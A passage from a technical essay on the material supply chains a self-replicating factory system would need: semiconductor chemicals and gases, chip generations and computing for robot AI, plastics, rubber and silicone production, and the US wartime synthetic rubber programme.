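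A shortage further up the chain can hold up the toolmakers. *중 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026) reports that in December 2026, Chinese export controls left makers of laser equipment for fabs short of parts containing germanium. The controls also restricted gallium and yttrium. A self-replicating system would need a separate extraction plant for each of these elements.

Even a large industrial country can struggle to make a single material. China uses more photoresist than any other country, but in 2025 it made only about 3 percent of what it needed for scanners with krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers, and less than 1 percent for the finer argon fluoride (ArF) type, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*. Japan makes an estimated 50 to 80 percent of the world's photoresist. China has a huge plastics industry, but a photoresist must also be extremely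 clean, behave the same in every batch and suit the fab's other steps. For each new generation of chips, the supplier and the fab run hundreds of test cycles together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*.

Fab machines also contain chips. A seed could arrive with these installed, just as its first furnaces would arrive with linings. But to copy the fab without imports, the system would have to make chips good enough to control the next fab's scanners, pumps and robots.

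### Plastics, oils and gases inside the fab

Fabs use both "metals and semiconductors" and "plastics, rubber and oils", which complicates the view that machines could handle the first group more easily than the second. The table below lists existing replacements, but most suit small-scale work or older chips better than a modern fab.

| Job in the fab or packaging plant | Usual material | Possible replacement |
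|---|---|---|
| Patterning | Photoresist dissolved in an organic solvent | Silicon-based resist for electron beams, which still needs a solvent |
| Polishing | Polyurethane pads and a liquid with fine abrasive | No polishing between layers, which limits the wiring |
| Sealing vacuum chambers | Rings of fluoroelastomer, a rubber that contains fluorine | Soft metal gaskets, which usually seal only once |
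| Lubricating vacuum pumps | Fluorinated oil or grease | Magnetic bearings, for some of the pumps |
| Carrying wafers | Polycarbonate and similar plastics | Metal boxes, which are heavier and can shed particles |
| Carrying acids | Pipes and tanks of fluorine-containing plastic | Plasma etching, which reduces the need for acids |
| Packaging | Epoxy resin filled with silica powder | Ceramic or metal cases, which are bulkier |

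Some of these materials last for years, but resist and polishing pads are used up. If a wafer needs 60 coats of resist at 2 millilitres each, it takes about 120 grams, nearly its own weight. Nearly all of this resist, which is mostly solvent, spins off the wafer's edge. Qnity, which supplies polishing pads to TSMC and Intel, reported 20 percent growth in its polishing business in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Qnity Bets On Local Production To Win More AI Chip Business*.

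Photoresists' dependence on crude oil became obvious in 2026, when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Japan gets more than 40 percent of its naphtha, a light liquid from oil refining, from the Middle East. Chemical plants called crackers heat naphtha to make propylene, which other plants turn into propylene oxide and then into PGME and PGMEA, two solvents that photoresists need. By late April, Japanese resist makers were warning Samsung and SK hynix about supplies, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026).

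The price of naphtha nearly doubled, from about $600 to $1,190 a tonne, and six of Japan's twelve crackers cut production. The price of PGMEA, a photoresist solvent, rose 40 to 50 percent, according to 鉅亨網's *石腦油斷供引爆連鎖反應 光阻溶劑原料全面漲價 晶片業遭暴擊*. The resist makers considered buying solvents from South Korea or China instead. But chipmakers have to retest their processes after such a change, which TrendForce says typically takes about a year, and they usually hold only weeks to months of stock.

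*Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (Chiang, 2026) reported in July that costs were rising but that there was no direct chip shortage yet. Besides solvents, chipmaking is connected to the Gulf through photoresist polymers, which are made using Gulf petrochemicals, according to TechInsights' *Strait of Hormuz*.

Mineral acids can depend on oil too. Fabs etch and clean wafers with hydrogen fluoride, which producers make from the mineral fluorite and sulphuric acid. Most of the sulphur for that acid comes from cleaning oil and natural gas. According to Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers brace for hydrogen fluoride pricing shock*, sulphuric acid makes up over half the cost of producing hydrogen fluoride, whose price rose by up to 130 percent between the start of 2026 and mid-April.

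### How fabs coped with a loss of gas supplies

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals into those chambers. Producers extract it from certain natural gas fields. Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan in Qatar on 28 February 2026, and about 30 percent of the world's helium supply disappeared within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Taiwan was especially exposed because Qatar had supplied nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

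Within a month, the helium shortage had affected production at VAT, a Swiss company that makes components for chipmaking tools, according to Reuters (*Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026). Fabs coped by using stocks and finding new suppliers. Wang (2026) found from customs data that the United States had become the main helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan by July (*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November a chemist told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

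Older chips probably need less helium, but the published amounts are doubtful. A consultant quoted in Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* says 45-nanometre chips use 8 to 10 litres of liquid helium per wafer and 2-nanometre chips use about 240 litres. A litre of liquid becomes about 0.7 cubic metres of gas, so at 8 litres per wafer, 9 million wafers a month would use about 600 million cubic metres a year, three times world production. The figures would make sense as litres of gas, because even 240 litres per wafer would then use only about 14 percent of world production.

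An accident at one plant can also threaten several chipmakers. In August 2025 a fire at Kanto Denka's factory in Shibukawa, Japan, killed a worker and damaged one of two lines making nitrogen trifluoride, a gas that cleans the inside of chipmaking machines. Authorities halted production. The plant's customers included TSMC, Samsung and Micron, according to TrendForce (2025), and Japan's government planned to import more of the gas from South Korea. The memory maker Kioxia expected no immediate effect because it had stock and other suppliers, according to Claims Journal (2025).

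Other shortages followed in 2026. The price of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that fabs use to deposit tungsten wiring, rose quickly after a supply shock in Japan, according to Liang (2026) in *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*. By August, fabs were competing for the plastic boxes that carry wafers, according to Liu (2026) in *Rising material costs and FOUP shortages threaten semiconductor supply chains*.

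In these cases, today's fabs survived the loss of a major supplier by drawing on spare stock and on factories elsewhere. A compact self-replicating system with one plant for each gas would have no other source if a plant failed. It would have to build duplicate plants, which would slow its growth, or hold large stocks of everything.

### Older chips and smaller fabs

A system that only needed to control motors could make much simpler chips. The ARM1 processor of 1985 had about 25,000 transistors on half a square centimetre of silicon, with features 3 micrometres wide. It executed roughly 3 million instructions a second. A motor controller that adjusts the current 10,000 times a second could therefore use

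3,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 300 instructions per adjustment

which is enough for a simple control program. An Autofac with 20 motors would need about 20 such processors, or 10 square centimetres of silicon, plus memory and power transistors.

Even these old chips are far better than vacuum tubes, which Ellery proposes for the Moon. The ENIAC computer of 1945 had about 18,000 tubes, fewer than the number of transistors in the ARM1, yet it weighed roughly 27 tonnes and drew 150 kilowatts. Ellery would avoid building anything that large by using small networks of artificial neurons, but these can't run ordinary programs.

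Making chips with features of a few micrometres avoids many of the hardest steps. Mercury lamps can expose the resist, so the fab needs no EUV source or laser. Small dust particles do less damage, and chips with only one or two layers of wiring don't need polishing between layers. The resist is also easier to make, because it uses a phenolic resin, a relative of Bakelite. 鉅亨網 reports that a Chinese company already mass-produces this resin for resists, although China makes little of the advanced types.

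One person can do some of this work. In 2021 the American student Sam Zeloof made chips with about 100 transistors each in his parents' garage. He carried out only the last part of the process chain, using wafers and chemicals he had bought and second-hand laboratory equipment.

Japan's "Minimal Fab" is a more complete small system. Its wafers are half an inch across, about the size of one large chip, and each machine is about 30 centimetres wide. The wafers travel in sealed capsules, which removes the need for a clean room. Small machines are easier for an Autofac to build, and a mistake spoils only one small wafer. But a robot has to load and unload a machine for every square centimetre of wafer, while a 300-millimetre wafer carries about 700 square centimetres through each step at once.

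Small fabs still need polysilicon, pure gases and photoresist. Distillation columns and crystal pullers work at small scale, but each needs its own heaters, seals and instruments. Recycled chips can't replace new wafers, because removing their layers leaves thin, contaminated silicon that the plant would have to purify again.

### Writing patterns with an electron beam

An electron-beam writer works much like a scanning electron microscope. Magnetic coils steer a fine beam across the wafer, and the beam switches on wherever the pattern requires it. The writer needs a vacuum, high voltages and very steady electronics, but no mask, laser or precision lens. Chipmakers consider it far too slow for mass production, but that speed might be acceptable in a self-replicating system because the system could build the writer itself.

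The writing time depends on the dose (the electric charge that each square centimetre of resist needs), the area to expose and the beam current:

time = dose × area ÷ current

With a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, an area of 1 square centimetre and a current of 1 nanoampere, this gives

(30 × 10⁻⁶ × 1) ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 30,000 seconds, or about 8 hours

for one layer. A modern scanner that exposes 200 large wafers an hour covers about 140,000 square centimetres in that hour, over a million times as much.

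At that speed, a chip with ten layers takes about 83 hours to write. In the five weeks that an Autofac needs to copy itself, one writer could finish about 10 square centimetres, enough for the motor controllers of a single copy. Every Autofac would therefore need its own writer, which would also have to be copied every five weeks. If the beam has to expose only a quarter of the area, writing takes a quarter of the time. But acrylic, one of the simplest resists to make, typically needs several times the dose, which could cancel out the gain.

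A stronger beam helps more. At 100 nanoamperes each layer takes 5 minutes, and one writer could supply about 100 Autofacs, ignoring the time for loading, alignment and repairs. Electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam makes a wider spot, but this matters much less for features of several micrometres than for nanometre features.

The beam writer may be most useful for making masks. Every Autofac needs the same few kinds of chip, so the beam could write each pattern once and a mercury lamp could then print it on thousands of wafers. Even at a beam current of 1 nanoampere, writing a set of ten masks for a 1-square-centimetre chip would take three and a half days. Maskless writing is more useful when a system needs only a few copies of a chip or keeps changing the design.

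### Computing for the AI

Motor control takes little computing, but the AI that directs the motors takes a lot. Feynman leaves that AI in a distant data centre. Nobody knows how much computing a capable robot machinist would need. Chips for self-driving cars perform about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) simple operations a second, which is a modest starting point for an estimate.

At 3 micrometres, a square centimetre holds roughly 80,000 transistors. That is room for about 25 circuits that each multiply and add two small numbers. Running at 6 megahertz, they would perform

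25 × 2 × 6,000,000 = 300 million operations a second

so one robot would need about 330,000 of these chips, or 33 square metres of silicon. If each chip used a watt, they would draw 330 kilowatts, compared with 3 for the whole Autofac. Memory would be an even bigger problem. An AI model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about a million 64-kilobit memory chips of the early 1980s.

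Newer generations of chips are far more capable. Google's first AI processor, which it began using in 2015, was made with a 28-nanometre process and performed up to 92 trillion operations a second. But it could read only about 34 gigabytes a second from its main memory, so a model that had to read 8 gigabytes for each output would produce only about four outputs a second. That might be fast enough to plan a machine's next cut, while a smaller model handled quick reactions such as catching a slipping part.

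| Chip generation | Typical light source | Plausible job in a self-replicating system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 micrometres (about 1980) | Mercury lamp | Controlling a motor |
| 0.35 micrometres (mid-1990s) | Mercury lamp | Coordinating a machine tool, simple image processing |
| 28 nanometres (about 2011) | ArF laser, with water between lens and wafer | Running a modest AI model for one robot |
| 5 nanometres and below (since 2020) | EUV | Training and running the largest AI models |

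A 28-nanometre fab needs scanners with ArF lasers, though not EUV, and these scanners are among the machines that ASML can't make fast enough. It also needs ArF resist, and China makes less than 1 percent of the ArF resist it needs. A small fab that could make motor controllers therefore couldn't make a chip that can run even a modest AI model.

A system could make its simple chips and import the AI chips. The bare silicon for a computer like the one in a self-driving car weighs only a few grams, but every new robot would need its own imported chips unless several robots shared them. Sharing works well for planning and fault diagnosis, because every Autofac does the same jobs, but less well for guiding robot hands that are all moving at once.

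### Motor drives, sensors, circuit boards and solar cells

A motor drive turns the processor's weak signals into large currents. Its power transistors have features of around a micrometre or more, so an older fab can make them, but they need thick, very pure silicon to withstand high voltages. Older equipment is also in demand for other uses. Hardwareluxx reported that in November 2026 the wafer maker Formosa Sumco was rationing 200-millimetre wafers, partly because AI servers need so many power-management chips. A machine could instead use motors with carbon brushes and mechanical switches, but the brushes wear out and the speed is harder to control.

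Some sensors need no semiconductor. A resolver, which measures the angle of a shaft, consists of copper coils on steel cores and works well in hot, dirty places, though a chip still has to interpret its signals. Cameras are harder to replace, because a useful image needs hundreds of thousands of light-sensitive points. A robot that works by touch alone would be slow at finding and fitting parts. The fabs of the 1990s could make image sensors with that many points.

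Manufacturers make circuit boards by pressing glass cloth and epoxy resin, a polymer, together with copper foil. They then protect the wiring pattern with resist and dissolve the rest of the copper. Machines already place the components and solder them to the board with few workers. Ceramic plates with printed metal tracks can replace resin boards, but they break more easily and have to be smaller.

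Solar cells start with the same polysilicon as chips but need far less processing. A cell is essentially one large diode that covers the whole wafer. A factory can make one in around ten main steps and can print the metal lines onto the cell's surface. It then seals the cells between sheets of glass, usually with a plastic film that keeps out water.

Solar panels would require much more silicon than the chips do. An Autofac that draws 3 kilowatts day and night would need about 15 kilowatts of panels at a sunny site, where panels produce on average a fifth of their rated power. At 50 kilograms per kilowatt, the panels would weigh 750 kilograms, 15 times as much as the Autofac. They would contain about 30 kilograms of silicon, compared with about 2 grams in the 10 square centimetres of chips in the motor controllers. The wind generators that Feynman suggests would suit a machine shop better,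 since they are mostly steel and need silicon only for their control electronics.

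## Making plastics and rubber, or doing without them

A wind generator is mostly steel, but its windings need insulation, its bearings need seals and its tower needs paint. Manufacturers usually make all three from polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics and rubber. Hoses, drive belts, tyres and glue are mostly polymers too. Most machines contain only a small amount of polymer. The 26-tonne milling centre in the European study contained about 70 kilograms. If metals, glass and minerals could do most of these jobs, a self-replicating system could work with a very small chemical industry.

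### Wire insulation

Flexible wire insulation is the one plastic part that Feynman can't replace, and Marinko cites it as one reason a self-copying spacecraft would be hard to build. He argues that virtually all of it is organic polymer from a petrochemical industry, which relies on carbon that living things concentrated over hundreds of millions of years. Glass fibre, ceramics and mica also insulate, but they are brittle and heavy, and coating fine wire with them requires entirely different process chains. A reader replied that small machines run at low voltages, so a layer of silicon dioxide or a gap between the wires would be enough.

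Wires that never move can be insulated without plastic. Early electricians ran wires through houses on porcelain knobs, with air as the main insulator. Some fire alarm circuits use copper wires inside a copper tube packed with magnesium oxide powder, which survives fires that would melt plastic. But the cable is stiff, and every cut end needs a seal because the powder absorbs water from the air.

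Motor windings are harder to insulate without plastics, because the wire bends sharply as a machine winds it and thick insulation would leave less room for metal. Manufacturers use a polymer enamel a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. An alternative is aluminium wire, on which an electric current in an acid bath grows a hard layer of aluminium oxide. Ten micrometres of dry oxide can withstand a few hundred volts, far more than the voltage between neighbouring turns in a small motor.

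The weakness of the oxide is that it cracks when it stretches by about half a percent. Bending stretches the outer surface of a wire by roughly

stretch = thickness of the metal ÷ diameter of the bend

Oxide insulation cracks when a wire half a millimetre thick is wound on a core 40 millimetres across, because the wire stretches by 1.25 percent. Foil a tenth of a millimetre thick stretches by only 0.25 percent on the same core. Oxide insulation therefore suits large coils of foil better than the small motors in a robot's fingers.

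Before synthetic enamels, manufacturers wrapped motor wire in cotton, silk or paper and soaked it in varnish. The first undersea telegraph cables used gutta-percha, the dried latex of a tropical tree. These coverings are also polymers, but plants and silkworms make them. Marinko's objection is therefore weaker on Earth, where people built motors and telegraphs before the petrochemical industry existed. Cotton is thicker than enamel and chars at lower temperatures, so a cotton-insulated motor has to be larger or run at lower power.

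There is no simple substitute for plastic or rubber insulation on a cable that flexes every time a robot arm moves. Cloth wears through, and glass fibres break as they rub together. Ceramic beads threaded onto bare wire can insulate it in furnaces, where the wire rarely moves. Sliding contacts at the joints could replace some moving cables, but they wear and add noise to electrical signals.

The amount of plastic needed is small. Coating a hundred metres of 0.8-millimetre wire with a quarter of a millimetre of polyethylene takes about 80 grams. If that were enough for one Autofac, 15,000 Autofacs each making one copy a month would need about 14 tonnes a year.

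### Seals, hoses, belts and tyres

Other polymer parts have replacements that engineers used before synthetic rubber existed or still use where rubber would burn.

| Job | Usual material | Possible replacement | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing a fixed joint | Rubber ring | Soft copper ring, or two lapped steel faces | Needs stronger bolts and smoother surfaces |
| Sealing a turning shaft | Rubber lip | Close-fitting metal sleeve, or packed graphite | Leaks, or adds friction |
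| Bringing fluid to a moving part | Rubber hose | Corrugated metal hose, or pipes with swivel joints | Stiffer, and the metal cracks after many bends |
| Driving a shaft | Rubber or polyurethane belt | Chain, gears or leather belt | Noisier; chains and gears need lubrication |
| Rolling | Rubber tyre | Steel wheel on a rail, or wheel of steel mesh | Less grip, or a lighter load |
| Preventing rust | Paint | Zinc, fired glass enamel or an oil film | Zinc needs its own mine, enamel chips, oil washes off |
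| Joining parts | Glue | Screws, rivets, solder or welds | More weight or more heat |

Metal shaft seals show how accuracy can replace a material. Oil leaks through the narrow gap between a shaft and its sleeve at a rate of

leakage = *w* × *h*³ × *p* ÷ (12 × *μ* × *L*)

where *w* is the distance around the shaft, *h* the width of the gap, *p* the pressure difference, *μ* the oil's viscosity and *L* the length of the sleeve. For a shaft 20 millimetres across in a sleeve 20 millimetres long, with a gap of 10 micrometres and ordinary hydraulic oil at 100 times atmospheric pressure, the leak is about 0.3 litres an hour. Halving the gap cuts it to an eighth. A shop that can lap metal to a few micrometres could therefore do without many rubber seals, if it collected the leaking oil and pumped it back. Keeping dust out would be harder, because a dry gap lets particles in and they scratch the shaft.

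Tyres are the largest use of rubber. According to Field's *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026), they took 70 percent of the rubber that the United States used before it lost its supplies in 1942. Machines inside a factory could run on steel wheels. A mine is more difficult, because the largest haul trucks have six tyres of about 5 tonnes each, and these last for around a year. A fleet of 78 such trucks would wear out

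78 × 6 × 5 = 2,340 tonnes of tyres a year

Railways can carry ore with very little friction, but steel wheels slip on the steep ramps that trucks climb out of a pit. A mine that relied on them would need hoists or much longer ramps. The car that NASA's astronauts drove on the Moon had wheels of woven steel wire, but it weighed well under a tonne, including its load.

### From carbon to polyethylene

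Plastics begin as small molecules that a catalyst or a reactive chemical joins into chains. Polyethylene comes from ethylene, a gas whose molecules each have two carbon and four hydrogen atoms. Manufacturers make it in several ways.

| Starting material | Route to ethylene | What else the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Oil or natural gas | Steam cracking, then distillation | Wells and often a refinery |
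| Coal | Coal to carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then methanol, then ethylene | A mine, and plants to remove ash and sulphur |
| Plants | Sugar to alcohol, then ethylene | Farmland, water and harvesting machines |
| Carbon dioxide and hydrogen | Methanol, then ethylene | Electrolysers and much more electricity |

A steam cracker heats oil or gas to about 850°C for less than a second, which breaks large molecules into smaller ones. The plant then cools the mixture, compresses it and separates it by distillation. Ethylene boils at −104°C, so distilling it takes powerful refrigeration. Crackers that use naphtha also make propylene, butadiene and benzene, which other plants turn into plastics and rubber. The process is efficient as long as every product has a use. A small system that needed only wire insulation would have to burn or store the other products.

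The coal and carbon dioxide routes both go through methanol, the simplest alcohol. Chinese companies already make ethylene from coal on a large scale. With carbon dioxide and hydrogen, the reactions are

CO₂ + 3H₂ → CH₃OH + H₂O

2CH₃OH → C₂H₄ + 2H₂O

or, overall,

2CO₂ + 6H₂ → C₂H₄ + 4H₂O

Making 28 kilograms of ethylene takes at least 88 kilograms of carbon dioxide and 12 kilograms of hydrogen. A kilogram of polyethylene therefore needs at least 3.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide and 0.43 kilograms of hydrogen. Making that much hydrogen takes about 22 kilowatt-hours, at 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

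A real plant needs more energy. If 80 percent of the carbon ends up in useful product, making the hydrogen takes 28 kilowatt-hours. Capturing 3.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide from the air might take another 8, at 2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Compression and distillation bring the total to roughly 40 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 14 for smelting a kilogram of aluminium and 3.5 for making a kilogram of steel with hydrogen.

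Most machines need so little plastic that the difference hardly matters. At that rate, making the milling centre's 70 kilograms of plastics and rubber would take about 2,800 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 86,000 for its 24.7 tonnes of iron and steel. Even if the machine contains four times as much plastic and rubber, they would add only 13 percent to the energy for the steel.

Making plastics from crops saves electricity but takes land. A hectare of Brazilian sugar cane yields about 7,000 litres of alcohol a year, enough to make at most 3.4 tonnes of ethylene, or the plastics and rubber in nearly 50 milling centres. One proposal for the Autofacs is to grow algae under electric lamps instead. A kilogram of polyethylene holds about 13 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy, so if the algae stored 3 percent of the electricity as chemical energy, making that kilogram would take at least 430 kilowatt-hours.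 Making it from hydrogen would take less than a tenth of that.

Making polyethylene from ethylene also involves a choice between high and low pressure. The older process compresses the gas to more than 1,500 times atmospheric pressure, which requires thick steel vessels and special compressors. A newer one works at low pressure but needs a catalyst, typically a titanium compound combined with an aluminium compound that can catch fire in air. A few parts per million of water or oxygen can spoil the catalyst. The older process might suit a system with plenty of steel and few chemicals, although its compressors are hard to build.

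### Rubber and its additives

Rubber is a tangle of long, flexible chain molecules. Stretching straightens the chains, and the random motion of their atoms pulls them back when the force stops. Raw rubber gets sticky when warm and slowly loses its shape because its chains can slide past one another. Vulcanisation, which means heating the rubber with sulphur, prevents this by forming bridges between the chains.

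Sulphur alone reacts slowly with rubber, so tyre makers add an accelerator, along with zinc oxide and stearic acid (which comes from fats) to help it work. They also add carbon black, a fine soot that makes the rubber stronger and more resistant to wear. For every 100 kilograms of rubber, a typical tyre tread contains about 50 kilograms of carbon black, 5 of zinc oxide, 2 of sulphur, 2 of stearic acid and 1 of accelerator, plus some oil and chemicals that slow ageing. Tyres also need steel wire or strong fibre to hold their shape. A system that could make rubber would therefore still need several more factories to make tyres.

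The most common synthetic rubber for tyres combines butadiene and styrene, in a ratio of about three to one by weight. One way to make butadiene starts from alcohol:

2C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2H₂O + H₂

Making butadiene from alcohol takes at least 1.7 kilograms of alcohol per kilogram of butadiene. Other factories make it by removing hydrogen from butane or butylene, gases that come from oil or natural gas. Styrene takes longer because it starts from benzene and ethylene and needs two more reactions. The rubber factory then mixes butadiene and styrene with soapy water and a chemical that starts the reaction, and the rubber molecules grow as long chains inside tiny droplets.

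Natural rubber, from the latex of the tree *Hevea brasiliensis*, still makes up nearly half of the world's rubber. Its chains are so regular that they line up into small crystals when stretched, which helps stop tears from spreading. It also heats less as a tyre flexes, so aircraft and heavy trucks rely on it. Chemical plants can make a close copy, synthetic polyisoprene, but it usually costs more.

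Rubber trees are poorly suited to machines. Workers usually tap each tree by hand, cutting away a thin strip of bark every few days. The trees also need a warm, wet climate and are vulnerable to disease. Henry Ford, whose River Rouge complex made nearly everything else in a car, began planting rubber trees in Brazil in 1928. Leaf blight killed the trees, and the company sold the land in 1945 after losing about $20 million, according to Field.

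Guayule, a shrub from the dry parts of Mexico and the southwestern United States, would be easier to mechanise. Its processors crushed the whole plant with stones in rotating drums and let the rubber float to the top of a tank. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, proposed that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of guayule. Harvesting a quarter of that land each year would have given about 71,400 long tons (72,500 tonnes) of rubber. But guayule takes four years to mature, so machines that doubled every few weeks would soon need far more rubber than their earlier plantings could supply.

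### Silicone rubber

Silicone rubber is about 32 percent carbon by weight, compared with 86 percent for polyethylene, because its only carbon is in the two small groups attached to each silicon atom in its backbone. This lower carbon content appeals to planners of lunar industry such as Ellery, because making a kilogram of silicone would require the carbon from a little over three tonnes of lunar soil, compared with nearly nine tonnes for a kilogram of polyethylene.

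To make it, a plant first reacts silicon with methyl chloride over a copper catalyst at about 300°C:

Si + 2CH₃Cl → (CH₃)₂SiCl₂

Water turns the product into silicone and hydrogen chloride. The hydrogen chloride then reacts with methanol to make more methyl chloride, so the plant reuses the chlorine. Overall, the reaction is

Si + 2CH₃OH → (CH₃)₂SiO + H₂O

A kilogram of silicone needs 0.38 kilograms of silicon, which takes about 4.5 kilowatt-hours to smelt. It also needs 0.86 kilograms of methanol, and making the hydrogen for that takes another 8.5 kilowatt-hours. The total is about 13 kilowatt-hours, compared with 22 for a kilogram of polyethylene, before losses in either case.

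Silicone saves less carbon than its composition suggests, because smelters normally use carbon to remove the oxygen from quartz. This takes at least 0.32 kilograms of carbon per kilogram of silicone, as much as the silicone itself contains. A lunar plant would have to recover this carbon from the furnace gas, but on Earth losing it would matter much less.

Purification is the difficult step in making silicone rubber. Along with the wanted compound, the first reaction makes a similar one that links to three neighbours instead of two, which turns long chains into a stiff network. The two liquids boil only about 4°C apart, so separating them takes tall distillation columns. The rubber also needs a filler of very fine silica, or it tears easily.

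Even with the filler, silicone is much weaker than natural rubber and swells in many oils, so it would make poor tyres, drive belts and hydraulic seals. But it insulates well and stays flexible from about −50°C to 200°C, so it would suit moving cables, which are hard to insulate any other way. A system that made silicon for chips or solar cells would already have the furnace and would already be distilling some chlorine compounds.

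### The wartime rubber programme

The United States had to replace natural rubber quickly during the Second World War. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of the American supply. Field reports that the stockpile peaked in April at 634,000 long tons, enough for about ten months at the 1941 rate of use. That September, Conant, Compton and Baruch calculated in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (1942) that essential needs to the end of 1943 would exceed stocks and imports by 211,000 tons. They recommended petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, solely to save tyres.

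Chemists had known how to make synthetic rubber for more than two decades when the United States entered the war, according to *The Synthetic Rubber Program*, a history of the wartime research. The German company IG Farben had invented Buna S, the butadiene and styrene rubber that the programme mainly used, and Standard Oil had worked on making it in large quantities. American companies already sold styrene. The Soviet Union had made synthetic rubber for more than ten years and offered to exchange information in February 1942. Conant and colleagues found that American officials hadn't taken up the offer.

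Butadiene was the main difficulty, because it had no other commercial use and American companies had little experience making it. In all, the government built 51 plants for about $700 million. The table combines Field's figures for rubber use with output figures for Buna S and the alcohol shares from the US Senate's *Synthetic Rubber* (1958).

| Year | Rubber used, natural and synthetic (long tons) | Buna S made (long tons) | Butadiene made from alcohol |
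|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 781,000 | Very little | Not available |
| 1942 | 394,000 | 4,000 | Not available |
| 1943 | 489,000 | 182,000 | 82% |
| 1944 | 711,000 | 670,000 | 65% |

Output of Buna S, a synthetic rubber, doubled about every three months from 1942 to 1944. But the plants made less than half of the 400,000 tons planned for 1943. Conant and colleagues, who had reported that plan, had warned that a four-month delay could cause such a shortfall.

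The simplest butadiene process, which started from alcohol, did best. Plants using it ran at up to 213 percent of their rated capacity, according to the US Senate study. Phillips Petroleum's plant, which started from butane, never got above 60 percent in 1944, partly because of technical trouble and partly because the aviation fuel programme took some of its materials. Oil was the cheaper raw material in the long run, but alcohol plants needed less equipment and used a process already proved in other countries. A self-replicating system that had to grow quickly could also use a simpler, proven process, even if it took more energy.

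To save equipment, some designers left out bypass valves, spare pumps and compressors. The plants then had to shut down while crews installed the missing units and replaced broken pipes. Second-hand equipment caused similar trouble. Leaving out spares would also shorten a compact replicator's parts list, but one failed pump could then stop the whole plant.

Mixing capacity, carbon black and rayon were in short supply as well as rubber. According to Field, mixtures of synthetic and natural rubber took up to a third more labour to process than natural rubber alone. Factories couldn't mix enough of them, which limited production from January to August 1944. In early 1945 a shortage of carbon black forced tyre makers to cut their working week from seven days to six. *Industrial Transitions in the Black* (2021) describes how the government also had to mobilise the separate industry that made carbon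 black. Large truck tyres could contain more synthetic rubber if they had rayon cord, but rayon stayed scarce despite a $75 million expansion.

Synthetic rubber never fully replaced natural rubber during the war. *Scarcity in the Modern World* (Jonsson, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) puts natural rubber use in 1945 at about 14 percent of its 1941 level. The rubber in aircraft tyres had to be entirely natural, and most other products needed some natural rubber. The country imported 583,000 long tons between 1942 and 1945, but its stock had fallen to 94,000 long tons by the end of 1944. Officials forecast that the stock would run out in 1946 if the war went on.

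A public collection in June 1942 brought in about 400,000 tons of scrap rubber, which Conant and colleagues expected to yield 300,000 tons of usable material. Reclaimed rubber helped, but tyres made with it lasted less than half as long as tyres made with new natural rubber. Machines could recycle worn tyres too, but they would need new rubber to keep up the quality and to build more vehicles.

The programme is stronger evidence about the chemistry than about whether machines could make rubber on their own. It shows that an industrial country can replace most of a crucial material in about two years, once it knows how. But the country already had steelworks, refineries and makers of pumps and valves, and its rubber plants still competed with the aviation fuel programme for equipment. A self-replicating system would have to make all of that equipment itself.

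Some of the delays were political. Field blames much of the slow start on Jesse Jones, who controlled government lending and cancelled an early version of the programme in February 1941 to save money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten months later, nobody had started building a butadiene plant. Machines with finished designs could skip such disputes and much of the research, which produced 8,000 technical reports between 1942 and 1953.

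Field also calculates that buying and storing natural rubber equal to the programme's whole wartime output would have been cheaper, at about $780 million, compared with nearly $2.2 billion to build the plants and run them for two years. Natural rubber keeps for three to five years, so a stockpile could have worked for a short war. It would work less well for machines that multiply. If their use of rubber doubled every five weeks, a stock that would last ten years at the starting rate would run out in about 31 weeks.

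### What is hard for machines here

Handling materials is easier to automate in a chemical plant than in a machine shop, because liquids and gases flow through pipes and nobody has to pick up a part or clamp it straight. Instruments measure temperature, pressure and flow, and controllers adjust the valves. Operators watch from a control room, while a few others walk round the plant to take samples, look for leaks and change filters.

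Shell's plant at Monaca, Pennsylvania, can make 1.6 million tonnes of polyethylene a year with about 600 permanent staff, or nearly 2,700 tonnes per person. Construction took about five years and employed more than 8,000 people at its peak. Building such plants is therefore a bigger obstacle for machines than running them.

Overhauls also need many people at once. A large cracker typically shuts down every five years or so, while crews open vessels, clean pipes and replace worn parts. If 2,000 people worked for six weeks, the average over five years would be

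2,000 × 6 ÷ (5 × 52) = about 46 full-time workers

which is a small addition to a staff of 600. Robots could move from plant to plant, so that each one didn't need its own overhaul crew. They would still have to do unfamiliar jobs in cramped, dirty vessels, often under time pressure.

The number of different plants is a more lasting problem. Making polyethylene from air requires plants for hydrogen, carbon dioxide, methanol, ethylene and polymerisation, and a supply of catalysts. Silicone adds a silicon furnace and plants for the chlorine compounds. Tyres add butadiene, styrene, carbon black, sulphur, zinc oxide, accelerators and cord. Methanol can shorten this list because it can supply ethylene, the carbon groups in silicone and the formaldehyde in hard resins such as Bakelite. A designer who started with methanol could add one product at a time.

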